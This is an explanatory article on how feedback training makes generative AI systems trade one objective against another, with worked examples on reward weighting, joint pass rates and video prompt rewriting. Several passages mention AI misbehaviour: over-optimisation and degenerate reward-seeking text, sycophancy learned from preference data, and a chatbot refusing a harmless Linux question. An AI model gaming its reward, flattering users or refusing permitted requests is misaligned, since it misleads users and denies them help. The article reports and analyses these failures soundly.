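# Trade-offs between competing objectives in generative AI systems trained on feedback

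## How feedback training works and why one objective can suffer

Generative AI systems produce text, images, video or other material in response to a request, usually a typed prompt. Developers build them in two broad phases. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of existing material. In the second, people or programs score the model's outputs, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The general name for this is feedback optimisation, which also includes rewriting prompts to get higher-scoring outputs without changing the model.

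An output's objectives are the qualities it should have, such as accuracy, brevity or safety. Feedback optimisation often improves one objective and damages another. For example, a chatbot may become safer but start refusing harmless questions, or become more accurate but give much longer answers. When a model gets worse at things it could already do, developers call the loss an alignment tax. Trade-offs like these have several causes, some easier to fix than others.

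### How a score changes a model

A text model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. Software picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and feedback training depends on that variation.

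A text model that has only been pretrained does little more than continue a passage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of prompting the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

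Supervised fine-tuning begins that change. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers token by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose 2022 training method ChatGPT largely followed, used about 10,000 such examples. The model gets answers to imitate, but no information about which answers are better than others or which to avoid.

That information comes from preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In the usual version, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

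P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the choices people made.

Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for this step, compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Without it, the chatbot can learn to produce repetitive or nonsensical text that gets high scores.

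Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent, so developers often use a model to compare answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest documented large-scale version of this method, gives the judging model a written principle and asks which of two answers fits it better. As a rule of thumb, human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences have little noise but more bias. This difference matters for side effects because noise tends to average out over thousands of comparisons, while a bias keeps shifting the training in the same direction.

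Some tasks don't need that kind of judge. A program can check whether the final number in a maths answer is right, or run generated code against unit tests, and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Other set-ups give partial credit for the share of tests passed. Rubrics fall somewhere between that kind of judge and a program check. They list criteria for a single prompt (for example, exactly five museum artefacts, each from a different culture), and an AI judge marks the answer against them.

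In each case, the reward is the number that training is meant to increase. It stands in for one or more objectives and rarely matches them exactly. In a typical failure, which Lambert calls over-optimisation, the reward keeps rising while the quality that users would notice improves at first and then declines.

Feedback can also be used to train a prompt rewriter while the generator stays fixed. *PhyPrompt* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for videos that look good but break the laws of physics. For example, a user who asks for wine poured from a bottle into a glass may get a video in which the wine flows but the level in the glass hardly moves. Adding "The level in the glass rises steadily" to the prompt fixed this. *PhyPrompt* trains a language model to make such additions. The model writes four versions of each user's prompt, and the generator turns each version into a video. An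 automatic judge gives each video two scores from 1 to 5, one for its match to the prompt and one for physical plausibility, and these scores are used to update the rewriter. *APE* (2026) also trains a prompt rewriter by reinforcement learning, for generating and editing images.

### Several objectives in one number

When a judge returns two scores, the developer has to combine them into one reward. Developers commonly use a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each score counts. Suppose a developer has scored four versions of a medical chatbot from 0 to 10 on both accuracy and brevity.

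| Version | Accuracy | Brevity | Reward with equal weights (0.5, 0.5) | Reward with accuracy favoured (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Version B has the highest weighted score when the objectives are weighted equally, and A has the highest when accuracy is weighted heavily. A, B and C make up the Pareto front, the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. D lies inside the front because B is better on both objectives, so no choice of weights gives D the highest score.

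Suppose the developer starts from D, trains hard for accuracy and ends at A. Accuracy rises from 5 to 9 and brevity falls from 6 to 3. B shows that accuracy could have risen with no loss of brevity, but anyone comparing only D and A would report a trade-off.

Weighted sums can also miss outputs on the front. Without B in the table, D joins the front, since neither A nor C beats it on both scores. Yet for every choice of weights, either A or C has a higher reward than D. A developer who wanted D's compromise would have to combine the scores in another way. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) lists other methods, including multiplying the scores, ranking the objectives in strict order, and turning one objective into a limit that outputs must respect. Multiplication would give D 30 points, against 27 each for A and C.

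### When the reward leaves an objective out

A model can do worse on one objective because the reward omits it, because another part of the reward is easier to raise, because it draws on the same limited resource as another objective, or because the data or the raters make the two conflict.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formally model a person who gives a machine a reward that depends on only some of the attributes the person cares about. They assume that the person's utility rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and raising any attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources. The reward rises with every attribute it covers, and the machine raises it as high as it can.

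In the machine's final state, every attribute that the reward omits is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the reward covers. This would increase the reward, so the state would not be final.

That alone need not be bad, since the gains might outweigh the losses. A second theorem gives conditions under which they do not. Loosely, it requires a world in which going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce such a world, because each further unit of resource put into a rewarded attribute adds less utility, while each further unit taken from an omitted attribute removes more. Then, for any chosen level of utility, however low, optimisation ends below that level if the minimum possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough,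 whichever algorithm is used.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation service whose designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, but the reward counts only revenue and engagement. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100. With invented starting values of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, utility is 16. As resources move to the rewarded pair, utility rises to 20, with all four values at 5, and a developer who checked at that point would have seen only improvement. But the reward is then only 10 and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

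Real training may never get that far, because developers stop runs early and the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits extreme changes. A model may also begin with slack, so that the rewarded objective can rise for a while without making anything else worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the machine can hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, a suitably chosen reward rises only when utility does. Otherwise, the person can keep rewriting the reward to cover whatever matters most at the moment. This second remedy guarantees improvement only while the machine wastes no resources and changes things slowly compared with how often the person checks.

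### When the reward includes both objectives

Adding the missing objective to the reward may not be enough to improve it. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA paper on training with several rewards, reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximises that one whatever the weights. Part of the reason is probably how algorithms such as GRPO compare outputs. If every sampled answer to a hard problem is wrong, they all get the same accuracy score, and only differences in length or format are left to reinforce. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, notes that a reward component with widely varying scores can dominate the sum even when the others carry a fair weight.

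A conditioned reward addresses the problem more directly. It gives credit for the easy objective only when the hard one has reached a set threshold, so a short answer gets no credit for being short unless it is also correct. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this improved the prioritised objective more than a larger weight did.

Two objectives may also conflict because they depend on the same thing, such as the length of an answer. Liu and colleagues treat accuracy in maths and a limit on length as competing rewards. Models that reason in writing before they answer tend to do better when they write more, as Lambert notes, so a length limit can make them less accurate. But the two objectives compete only when the text that would be cut helps the model reach the right answer. A model that repeats itself can shorten its answers without losing accuracy, so the same objectives may conflict in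 some models but not others.

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict in preference alignment, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. A single label can also hide a conflict between objectives. When raters give one overall verdict and value warmth more than they mind errors, the reward model learns that trade-off, even though nobody explicitly set a weight for accuracy. Lambert traces some sycophancy, which is agreement with users at the expense of accuracy, to preference data that puts too much weight on being supportive.

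### Trade-offs that a better method could avoid

Some conflicts between objectives come from the request itself, since no system can give a one-word answer that also sets out a full proof. Others come from how developers trained the system. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which an early chatbot refuses to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program, on the grounds that harming living beings is wrong. The refusal protected nobody, so answering would have been more helpful and no less safe. Lambert blames the developers' guidelines for training data and the settings in which the chatbot ran, and thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training methods.

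Combining objectives in a weighted sum can also create a conflict. In a toy model with two adjustable numbers, raising the first by one unit adds 10 points of accuracy but lowers brevity by 1 point. Raising the second by one unit adds 1 point of brevity and does not change accuracy. Training on the equally weighted sum raises the two numbers in a ratio of 9 to 1, because those are their net effects on the sum, and brevity falls. Raising the first by 1 unit and the second by 2 would have improved both objectives.

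Chen and colleagues designed a method for this situation. It adjusts the weighted update to favour the objective that would otherwise gain least, but limits the adjustment so that the developer's weights still count. In tests on summarisation and safety, it reached better compromises than existing methods that also learn directly from preference pairs. Such corrections stop working at a Pareto-critical point, where no small change to the parameters improves every objective. A larger change, a different model or better data might still improve them all.

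One system that does better on both objectives is enough to show that a trade-off is avoidable, whereas a long run of failures may only reflect the methods tried. Wu and colleagues trained such a system in their video experiments. With users' original prompts, 43.4% of videos passed the test for matching the prompt and 55.8% passed the test for physical plausibility. Promptist, an earlier prompt rewriter designed for still images, raised plausibility to 58.2% but lowered matching to 41.2%, which looks like a trade-off. With the same generator, the largest rewriter that Wu and colleagues trained raised matching to 47.8% and plausibility to 66.8%. The original prompts therefore lay inside the Pareto front, and plausibility could improve without reducing matching. With 500 test prompts, Promptist's loss in matching amounts to 11 videos and could be chance. The new rewriter's gain of 55 videos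 in plausibility is much firmer than its gain of 22 in matching.

Wu and colleagues also found that their method beat rewriters trained on either objective alone, which shows that training for a single objective had stopped short of the best available result even on that objective. On the basis of this result, they describe the method as going beyond "static Pareto frontiers", although by definition no method can go beyond the true frontier.

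## How a joint pass rate differs from an average score

In Wu and colleagues' tests of videos generated from users' original prompts, 43.4% passed for matching the prompt and 55.8% passed for plausibility. The share that passed both tests could be anywhere from 0% to 43.4%. A user needs the right scene and believable physics in the same video, so this joint share matters more than either rate alone.

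Suppose a developer collects N outputs and runs the same k tests on each. Let s_ij be 1 if output i passes test j, and 0 if it fails. Three measures follow:

Single-test pass rate for test j: p_j = (1/N) Σᵢ s_ij

Averaged score: A = (1/Nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ s_ij

Joint pass rate: J = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ s_ij

The product in the last line is 1 only when an output passes every test. The averaged score is the mean of the single-test pass rates, but the joint pass rate also depends on which outputs fail each test. With one test, all three measures are equal.

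Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, call the average score "instruction-level accuracy" and the joint pass rate "prompt-level accuracy". Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, call them the soft and hard success rates, respectively. When outputs have different numbers of tests, there are two ways to calculate the average. If one output passes its only test and another fails all nine of its tests, scoring each output separately and then averaging the two scores gives 50%, while pooling all ten results gives 10%.

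### Two tests

Take two tests that outputs pass at rates p and q. Every output that passes both also passes each one, so the joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of p and q. For the lower limit, a share 1 − p fails one test and a share 1 − q fails the other. Even if no output fails both, at most (1 − p) + (1 − q) fail something, which leaves at least p + q − 1 passing both. Therefore:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(p, q)

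If passing one test makes an output neither more nor less likely to pass the other, the passes are independent and J = pq.

Suppose a model produces ten outputs and seven pass each test. The three that fail one test may or may not fail the others.

| Outputs failing both tests | Outputs failing only one | Outputs passing both | Averaged score | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 70% | 40% |
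| 1 | 4 | 5 | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 70% | 70% |

If passing one test were independent of passing the other, the expected joint rate would be 49%, close to the second row. The two measures can also rank models differently. Suppose another model passes each test on six of ten outputs, and the same four outputs fail both. Its average score and joint rate are both 60%, so it ranks below the model in the top row on average score but above it on joint rate.

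For the same reason, the joint rate may not rise even when both single-test rates do. The best prompt rewriter in the video experiments had single-test rates of 47.8% and 66.8%, so its joint rate could be anywhere from 14.6% to 47.8%. The low end is well below the 43.4% that was possible before.

### More than two tests

The gap between the two measures usually widens as more tests are added. If 90% of outputs pass each of ten independent tests, the joint rate is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the tests are not independent, the joint rate can be as high as 90%, when the same outputs fail every test, or as low as zero, when every output fails exactly one. The average score is 90% in all of these cases. To reach a joint rate of 90% on ten independent tests, a model must pass each one about 99% of the time.

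Real joint pass rates can be close to what they would be if the tests were independent. When Harada and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten instructions at once, such as a word count and a number of bullet points, its average score was 85% and its joint pass rate was 21%. Ten independent tests, each with an 85% chance of passing, would give a joint pass rate of 20%.

A single hard test can also keep the joint rate low, since J cannot exceed the lowest single-test rate. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 80% on six rules for writing code but followed all six only 1% of the time. It kept its lines within the length limit in 2% of cases.

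A joint pass rate over a very long list of requirements may be of little use to a developer. Tasks in *EIFBENCH* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) have 74 constraints on average, and a model that met each one independently 99% of the time would still complete fewer than half of such tasks. Each task contains about eight instructions with about nine constraints apiece. Zou and colleagues use an intermediate measure, the share of instructions for which the model meets every constraint.

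### What a joint rate above the product means

A joint rate J above pq can suggest that a model has learned to combine requirements, but the comparison only works if p and q come from the same outputs as J. Harada and colleagues tried to predict joint rates on ten instructions by multiplying single-test rates. Their predictions were off by an average of 34 percentage points when the single-test rates came from prompts with one instruction each, and by 2 points when they came from the ten-instruction prompts themselves.

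A similar problem affects one result in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), a study of 15 models. For prompts with a single constraint, the paper reports a "synergy" of 26 points, meaning that the joint pass rate is 26 points higher than predicted if constraints were independent. With only one constraint, the joint rate is just the pass rate for that constraint. It exceeds the prediction because the prediction uses pass rates pooled over prompts with up to 12 constraints, and models do worse when there are more constraints.

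Even with the right p and q, differences between prompts can push J above pq. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and outputs pass each test 90% of the time, while the other half are hard, and outputs pass each test 50% of the time. Within each half, passes are independent. Overall, p and q are both 70%, so pq is 49%. But the joint rate is 81% on the easy prompts and 25% on the hard ones, or 53% overall. The extra 4 points come entirely from the mix of prompts. (The reverse can happen too. If the prompts that are easy for one test are hard for the other, J falls below pq although nothing in the model makes the two conflict.)

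*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that differences between tasks accounted for between 59% and 95% of the variation in a model's scores on a coding benchmark. The rest came from differences between repeated runs of the same task.

Repeated outputs for the same prompt help because they hold its difficulty fixed. Say a model answers one prompt 20 times, and 10 answers pass each test. Independence predicts that about 5 pass both. If 9 do, something links the two tests within individual answers. One prompt proves little, so a developer would repeat this over many prompts and split the overall joint rate into three parts:

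J = pq + (covariance of pᵢ and qᵢ across prompts) + (average of Jᵢ − pᵢqᵢ)

Here pᵢ, qᵢ and Jᵢ are the rates for prompt i. The covariance is positive when prompts on which one test is easy to pass tend to be easy on the other test too. It accounts for the 4 points in the example above. The last term measures the link between the tests within prompts, and is the one relevant to combining requirements. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, similarly splits the variance of a single score into differences between questions and differences between answers to the same question.

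A developer cannot estimate the last term from one output per prompt, because Jᵢ − pᵢqᵢ is then always zero. With K outputs per prompt, the estimate averages (K − 1)/K of the true value unless the developer corrects for this, so with five outputs it is a fifth too low on average.

To see whether the link could be due to chance, the developer can shuffle the results of one test among the outputs for each prompt and recompute J many times. Shuffling keeps every pᵢ and qᵢ but breaks any link between the tests. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) applies the same idea to test whether a model's mistakes on separate questions go together. They did not when answers were drawn independently, but they did when runs reused a random seed, so each repeated output should have its own seed.

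A link within prompts still has several possible explanations:

- **The tests may depend on the same feature.** Vasileva measured the link between pairs of constraints with the phi coefficient, which is 0 for independent passes and 1 when two tests always give the same result. The mean was only 0.067. For two tests with 70% pass rates, that would raise the joint rate from 49% to about 50.4%. Among the strongest pairs, at about 0.5, were an acrostic and a required number of sentences. An answer with the wrong number of sentences fails both.
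- **The judge may let one impression colour both scores.** A rater who likes a video may mark it up on everything. Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *VIDEOPHY-2*, a test set for physical realism in generated video, guarded against a related bias by making the two ratings separate tasks. The people who rated the physics did not see the prompt.
- **An early success may make later ones easier.** In *Sanzaru* (2026), AI models have to work out a way of communicating in order to cut wires. They succeeded 79% of the time when the task needed one cut, which predicts 31% for five independent cuts, but the observed rate was 52%. The paper's explanation is that a team can reuse a protocol once it works. However, these figures are averages over several models, and mixing strong models with weak ones raises the joint rate just as mixing easy prompts with hard ones does.

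The joint pass rate can rise after training simply because the model has become better at each requirement separately. If training raises two independent pass rates from 50% to 70%, the joint rate nearly doubles, from 25% to 49%, and users get far more outputs that meet both requirements.

### When to use each measure

An average score reflects partial progress. A model that goes from passing five of ten tests on average to passing six has improved, but if the tests are independent, its joint pass rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.6%, a difference of two or three outputs in a sample of 500. Scores can also include partial credit for near misses on a single test. Under Vasileva's scoring, a 48-word answer to a prompt that asked for 50 words gets about 0.96, even though it fails the test. Partial credit also matters in training, because with an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO has nothing to reinforce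 if every sampled output fails at least one test.

Averages are also less noisy than joint rates. With 500 prompts, one output for each, and ten independent tests that each have a 90% pass rate, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 0.4 points for the average score and 2.1 points for the joint rate. This fivefold difference overstates the average's advantage, because the joint rate also changes more when the true pass rates change. If the pass rate on every test rises to 91%, the average gains 1 point and the joint rate gains about 4. Relative to its noise, the average is therefore only about 1.2 times as sensitive as the joint rate.

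The joint rate is the better guide when one failure spoils the output. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues cite legal templates with a fixed format, output that another program has to read, and safety rules that exclude certain content. In such cases, a system with an average score of 90% might almost never produce usable output.

Requiring a candidate to pass every test makes less sense when the tests are imperfect measurements of one quality. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) models a developer who uses automated tests to decide which trained models to release. Each test wrongly fails a good candidate 5% of the time and wrongly passes a flawed one 30% of the time, and there are 100 flawed candidates for every good one. With 20 independent tests, requiring all 20 passes keeps only 36% of the good candidates. Requiring at least 15 keeps nearly all of them, and more than 99% of the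 candidates kept are good.

Correlated tests weaken both rules, because a flaw that escapes one test tends to escape others. With a moderate correlation, only 86% of the models that pass even the strict rule are good. Pollanen adds that each individually mandatory requirement should have a separate check that every released model must pass.

### Thresholds and judging errors

A joint pass rate needs a definition of a pass. Bansal and colleagues have people rate each video from 1 to 5 for its match to the prompt and again for its physics, and a video passes if it scores at least 4 on both. Raising one of these scores from 1 to 3 therefore doesn't change the pass rate, but raising it from 3 to 4 does if the other score is already at least 4.

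The choice of cut-off can change which model has the higher joint pass rate. Suppose model M gets 4 on both scales for every video, while model N gets 5 on both for half its videos and 3 on both for the rest. Both models average 4 on each scale. M's joint rate is 100% with a cut-off of 4 and zero with a cut-off of 5, while N's is 50% with either. Reporting the joint rate at more than one cut-off would show this reversal.

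Judging errors also build up across tests. Suppose every output meets all ten criteria, and a judge recognises each one independently 95% of the time. Over many outputs, the measured average is 95%, but the measured joint rate is only 60%. A lenient judge inflates the joint rate instead. If every output fails exactly one of ten criteria and the judge overlooks 30% of those failures, the average rises from 90% to 93%, while the joint rate rises from zero to 30%.

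AI judges make enough errors for this to matter. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), judges labelled individual constraints correctly 77% to 86% of the time, and they often treated partly met constraints as fully met. When asked for each verdict five times, judges gave inconsistent answers on 3% to 35% of constraints. Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o as a judge with exact programs on the same ten-instruction task. The joint rate was 21.3% according to the programs and 65.7% according to GPT-4o.

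Developers can correct for a judge's errors if they know how common they are. Let θ be the true pass rate, a the chance that the judge passes a good output, and b the chance that it passes a bad one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard relationship, which in this notation is:

measured rate = aθ + b(1 − θ), so θ = (measured rate − b) / (a − b)

If a judge passes 90% of good outputs (a = 0.9) and 30% of bad ones (b = 0.3), the rates used as an illustration in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a true pass rate of 50% is measured as 60%. A developer can estimate a and b from a sample of outputs that people have labelled. For a joint pass rate, both must be estimated from the judge's verdicts on whole outputs. The value of b then depends on how many criteria the bad outputs fail, because the judge is more likely to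 pass an output that fails one criterion than one that fails five. If training turns bad outputs into near misses, b can rise, and a correction calculated before training will no longer be accurate.

Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the pass rates themselves. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that replacing one AI judge with another shifted a model's score by 5 to 9 points but left the ranking of models nearly unchanged.

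### Why conditional pass rates can mislead

Another way to combine two tests is to report the share of outputs passing one test that also pass the other. For videos, this would be the share of prompt-matching videos that are also physically plausible. It equals J/p, where J is the joint pass rate and p is the share of all videos that match the prompt.

Bansal and colleagues decided not to report the conditional rate, the share of prompt-matching videos that are also realistic, because a bad model can score high on it. Their example is a model that matches the prompt once in 1,000 attempts. If that one video is realistic, the conditional rate is 100%, while the joint rate is 0.1%.

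Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Suppose one model's videos match 60 of 100 prompts and 30 of those 60 are plausible, giving a conditional rate of 50%. Another model's videos match only the 20 easiest prompts and 16 of those are plausible, giving 80%. The second model looks better although it produced about half as many videos that pass both tests. The two rates also cover different prompts, because each counts only the videos that match their prompts.

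The conditional rate can still help with diagnosis if it is reported with p. Their product is J, so the two rates show whether a low joint rate comes mainly from videos that miss the prompt or from bad physics among the videos that match it.

A conditional pass rate excludes outputs that fail the main test, so those failures don't lower it. A conditioned reward has a similar name but not this weakness, because the model gets less reward when it fails the main test.

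## Video generation: obeying physics and matching the prompt

A generated video can obey the laws of physics or match its prompt without doing both. For example, a video of a tennis ball lying still on a court is physically correct but doesn't match a prompt for a serve.

### The two ratings

In *VIDEOPHY*, Bansal, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 688 short prompts about solids and liquids, such as "Bottle topples off the table". They asked annotators two yes-or-no questions, whether a video matched its prompt and whether it obeyed physics. The best of 12 generators, CogVideoX-5B, got a yes on both questions for 39.6% of prompts.

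The successor, VideoPhy-2, has 3,940 longer prompts covering 197 actions. It replaces yes-or-no judgments with ratings from 1 to 5 for prompt match and physics, and a video must score at least 4 on both to pass. The match rating reflects whether the objects, actions and relationships in the prompt appear in the video. On the physics scale, 1 means many violations of basic laws and 5 means none. Bansal and colleagues average three annotators' ratings and round to the nearest whole number, so a 5 and two 3s count as a 4.

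Wan2.1-14B, the best generator they tested in 2025, passed on 32.6% of prompts and 21.9% of a harder subset. Across all videos, the correlation between the two human ratings was 0.14, so a video that matched its prompt was only slightly more likely than others to have good physics.

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to guide training, so the same team trained an automatic judge, AutoEval, on about 50,000 human annotations. On new prompts, its scores correlate with human ratings at 0.47 for matching the prompt and 0.37 for obeying physics. It correctly predicts whether a video passes on both for 79.1% of videos. An older judge was right 75.6% of the time while recognising almost none of the good videos, because most videos fail. AutoEval's accuracy and its F1 score of 51.1 (a measure that ignores correctly failed videos) together imply that, in every 100 videos, it correctly passes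 about 11 and misjudges about 21.

### How the prompt rewriter learns

Wu and colleagues trained their prompt rewriter, PhyPrompt, using AutoEval's scores. They started with the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, and first used supervised fine-tuning on 160 worked examples. One example starts with a prompt in which someone pours out a can of soda in a space station. It includes the relevant law (lack of gravity), reasoning about its effects, and a revised prompt that adds that the liquid forms floating spherical droplets.

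Reinforcement learning with GRPO follows, for 250 steps. At each step, the generator CogVideoX-2B, whose parameters stay fixed, makes videos from four rewrites of a prompt. The training program combines AutoEval's match and physics scores into one reward, with weights that change as training goes on:

R = w × match + (1 − w) × physics, where w = e^(−αt/T)

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and α sets how fast the weight changes. At the start only match counts, and by the end almost only physics does. Suppose one version of a prompt gets 5 for match and 3 for physics, and another gets 3 and 5. When w is 0.9, their rewards are 4.8 and 3.2, so training favours the first. When w is 0.1, the rewards swap and training favours the second.

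Wu and colleagues compared this schedule with three fixed rewards, using the 7-billion-parameter rewriter and 500 test prompts. The figures are the percentages of videos that scored at least 4.

| Reward used in training | Match | Physics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 43.4 | 55.8 | 32.2 |
| Match only | 45.6 | 52.8 | 31.6 |
| Physics only | 39.4 | 65.2 | 33.4 |
| Equal weights | 45.0 | 60.2 | 35.4 |
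| Weight moving from match to physics | 47.8 | 66.8 | 40.8 |

Rewarding only physics or only prompt matching raised the pass rate for that objective and lowered it for the other, and the joint pass rate hardly changed. Weighting the two rewards equally improved both qualities, and the moving weights improved both more.

Wu and colleagues think the order explains this, because the rewriter first learns to keep the objects and relationships in the user's prompt and can then add physical detail to them. One of their examples, the prompt "Heavy hammer hits the nail into the wood plank", fits this account. After training with equal weights, the rewritten prompt described a hammer striking a plank but left out the nail, so no nail appeared in the video. After training with moving weights, it kept the nail and described the force driving it in.

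But the schedule differs from equal weights in the average weight it gives to match, as well as in its order. For w to get close to zero by the end, α must be about 3 or more, which means match receives at most a third of the weight on average over the run. A fixed reward with a third of the weight on match might do as well, and so might a schedule that runs from physics to match, but the experiment included neither.

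The training curves also don't show whether moving weights produce better videos than equal ones. The reward levelled off at about 4.2 with moving weights and 3.5 with equal ones, but AutoEval gives higher scores for physics than for matching the prompt, so shifting weight onto physics raises the reward even if the videos stay the same.

### Where averages mislead

Wu and colleagues also tested Promptist, the rewriter designed for still images, and PhyT2V, which has a language model revise each prompt over several rounds. The next table adds the mean of the two pass rates and gives the results as counts out of 500 videos.

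| Prompts | Match (%) | Physics (%) | Mean (%) | Videos passing both | Passing one only | Passing neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.4 | 55.8 | 49.6 | 161 | 174 | 165 |
| Promptist | 41.2 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 151 | 195 | 154 |
| PhyT2V | 45.0 | 62.0 | 53.5 | 181 | 173 | 146 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 44.8 | 64.6 | 54.7 | 171 | 205 | 124 |
| PhyPrompt-7B | 47.8 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 204 | 165 | 131 |

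Promptist produced 12 more videos with good physics than the original prompts did, but 11 fewer that matched the prompt, so the mean of the two rates rose by only 0.1 percentage points. The number of videos that passed both tests fell by 10, lowering the joint rate from 32.2% to 30.2%, a drop that a developer who looked only at the mean would miss.

The mean and the joint rate also rank untrained Qwen2.5-7B and PhyT2V in opposite orders. Qwen has the higher mean, 54.7% against 53.5%, but the lower joint rate, 34.2% against 36.2%. With Qwen, fewer videos fail on both counts and many more succeed on only one, which raises the mean but not the joint rate.

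Ten videos in 500 is a small difference, so the table doesn't prove that PhyT2V is the better rewriter. Promptist's loss is more convincing because it happened again on three other generators, where the joint rate fell by 2.0 to 2.6 points. On one of them, VideoCrafter2, the mean rose from 46.8% to 47.6% while the joint rate fell from 29.8% to 27.2%.

### Better at each, or better at combining them

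PhyPrompt raised the joint rate by 8.6 points. If the two qualities were independent, the joint rate would equal the product of the two pass rates, which rose from 24.2% to 31.9%. Improvement on each quality separately thus accounts for 7.7 of the 8.6 points, and the remaining 0.9 points amount to four or five videos.

Wu and colleagues trained the rewriter only on videos from CogVideoX-2B but also used it with three other generators. With those three, the product rose by more than the joint rate did.

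| Generator | Joint rate, original prompts → PhyPrompt-7B (%) | Product of pass rates, original prompts → PhyPrompt-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 32.2 → 40.8 | 24.2 → 31.9 |
| Lavie | 29.2 → 31.6 | 23.4 → 26.4 |
| VideoCrafter2 | 29.8 → 34.8 | 21.9 → 30.7 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 39.4 → 42.0 | 31.8 → 34.7 |

Comparing PhyPrompt with the untrained rewriter gives more support to the idea that it learned to combine the two qualities. From untrained Qwen2.5-7B to PhyPrompt-7B, the joint rate on CogVideoX-2B rose by 6.6 points and the product by 3.0, so the joint rate's surplus over the product grew by 3.6 points. The surplus also grew for the two smaller versions, by 3.2 and 1.7 points. The 7-billion-parameter version's gain did not carry over to the other three generators, where its surplus was slightly smaller after training than before.

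The original prompts also produced a surplus of 8 points. Some of it may come from prompts that are easy on both counts, which one video per prompt cannot rule out. Some may come from the judge, AutoEval, which produces both scores with one network, so a video that looks good overall could score higher on both. With the original prompts, the phi coefficient between the two passes is 0.32, well above the correlation of 0.14 between human ratings.

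With a different judge, videos passed both tests only slightly more often than they would if the two scores were independent. In *SPAR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol apply the VideoPhy-2 ratings to videos for 180 hard prompts. For the generator Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, 35.6% of videos passed on matching the prompt, 73.3% on physics and 27.2% on both, compared with the 26.1% expected under independence. This is only weak evidence that AutoEval links the scores too closely, because the videos and prompts differ from those in the PhyPrompt tests.

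The results are weak evidence that PhyPrompt is better at combining realistic physics with matching the prompt. Still, if the judge's ratings are accurate, users get about a quarter more videos that do both.

### How firm the gains are

The 8.6-point gain amounts to 43 videos. Treating the two sets of videos as independent samples gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 14 points. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both sets used the same prompts. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

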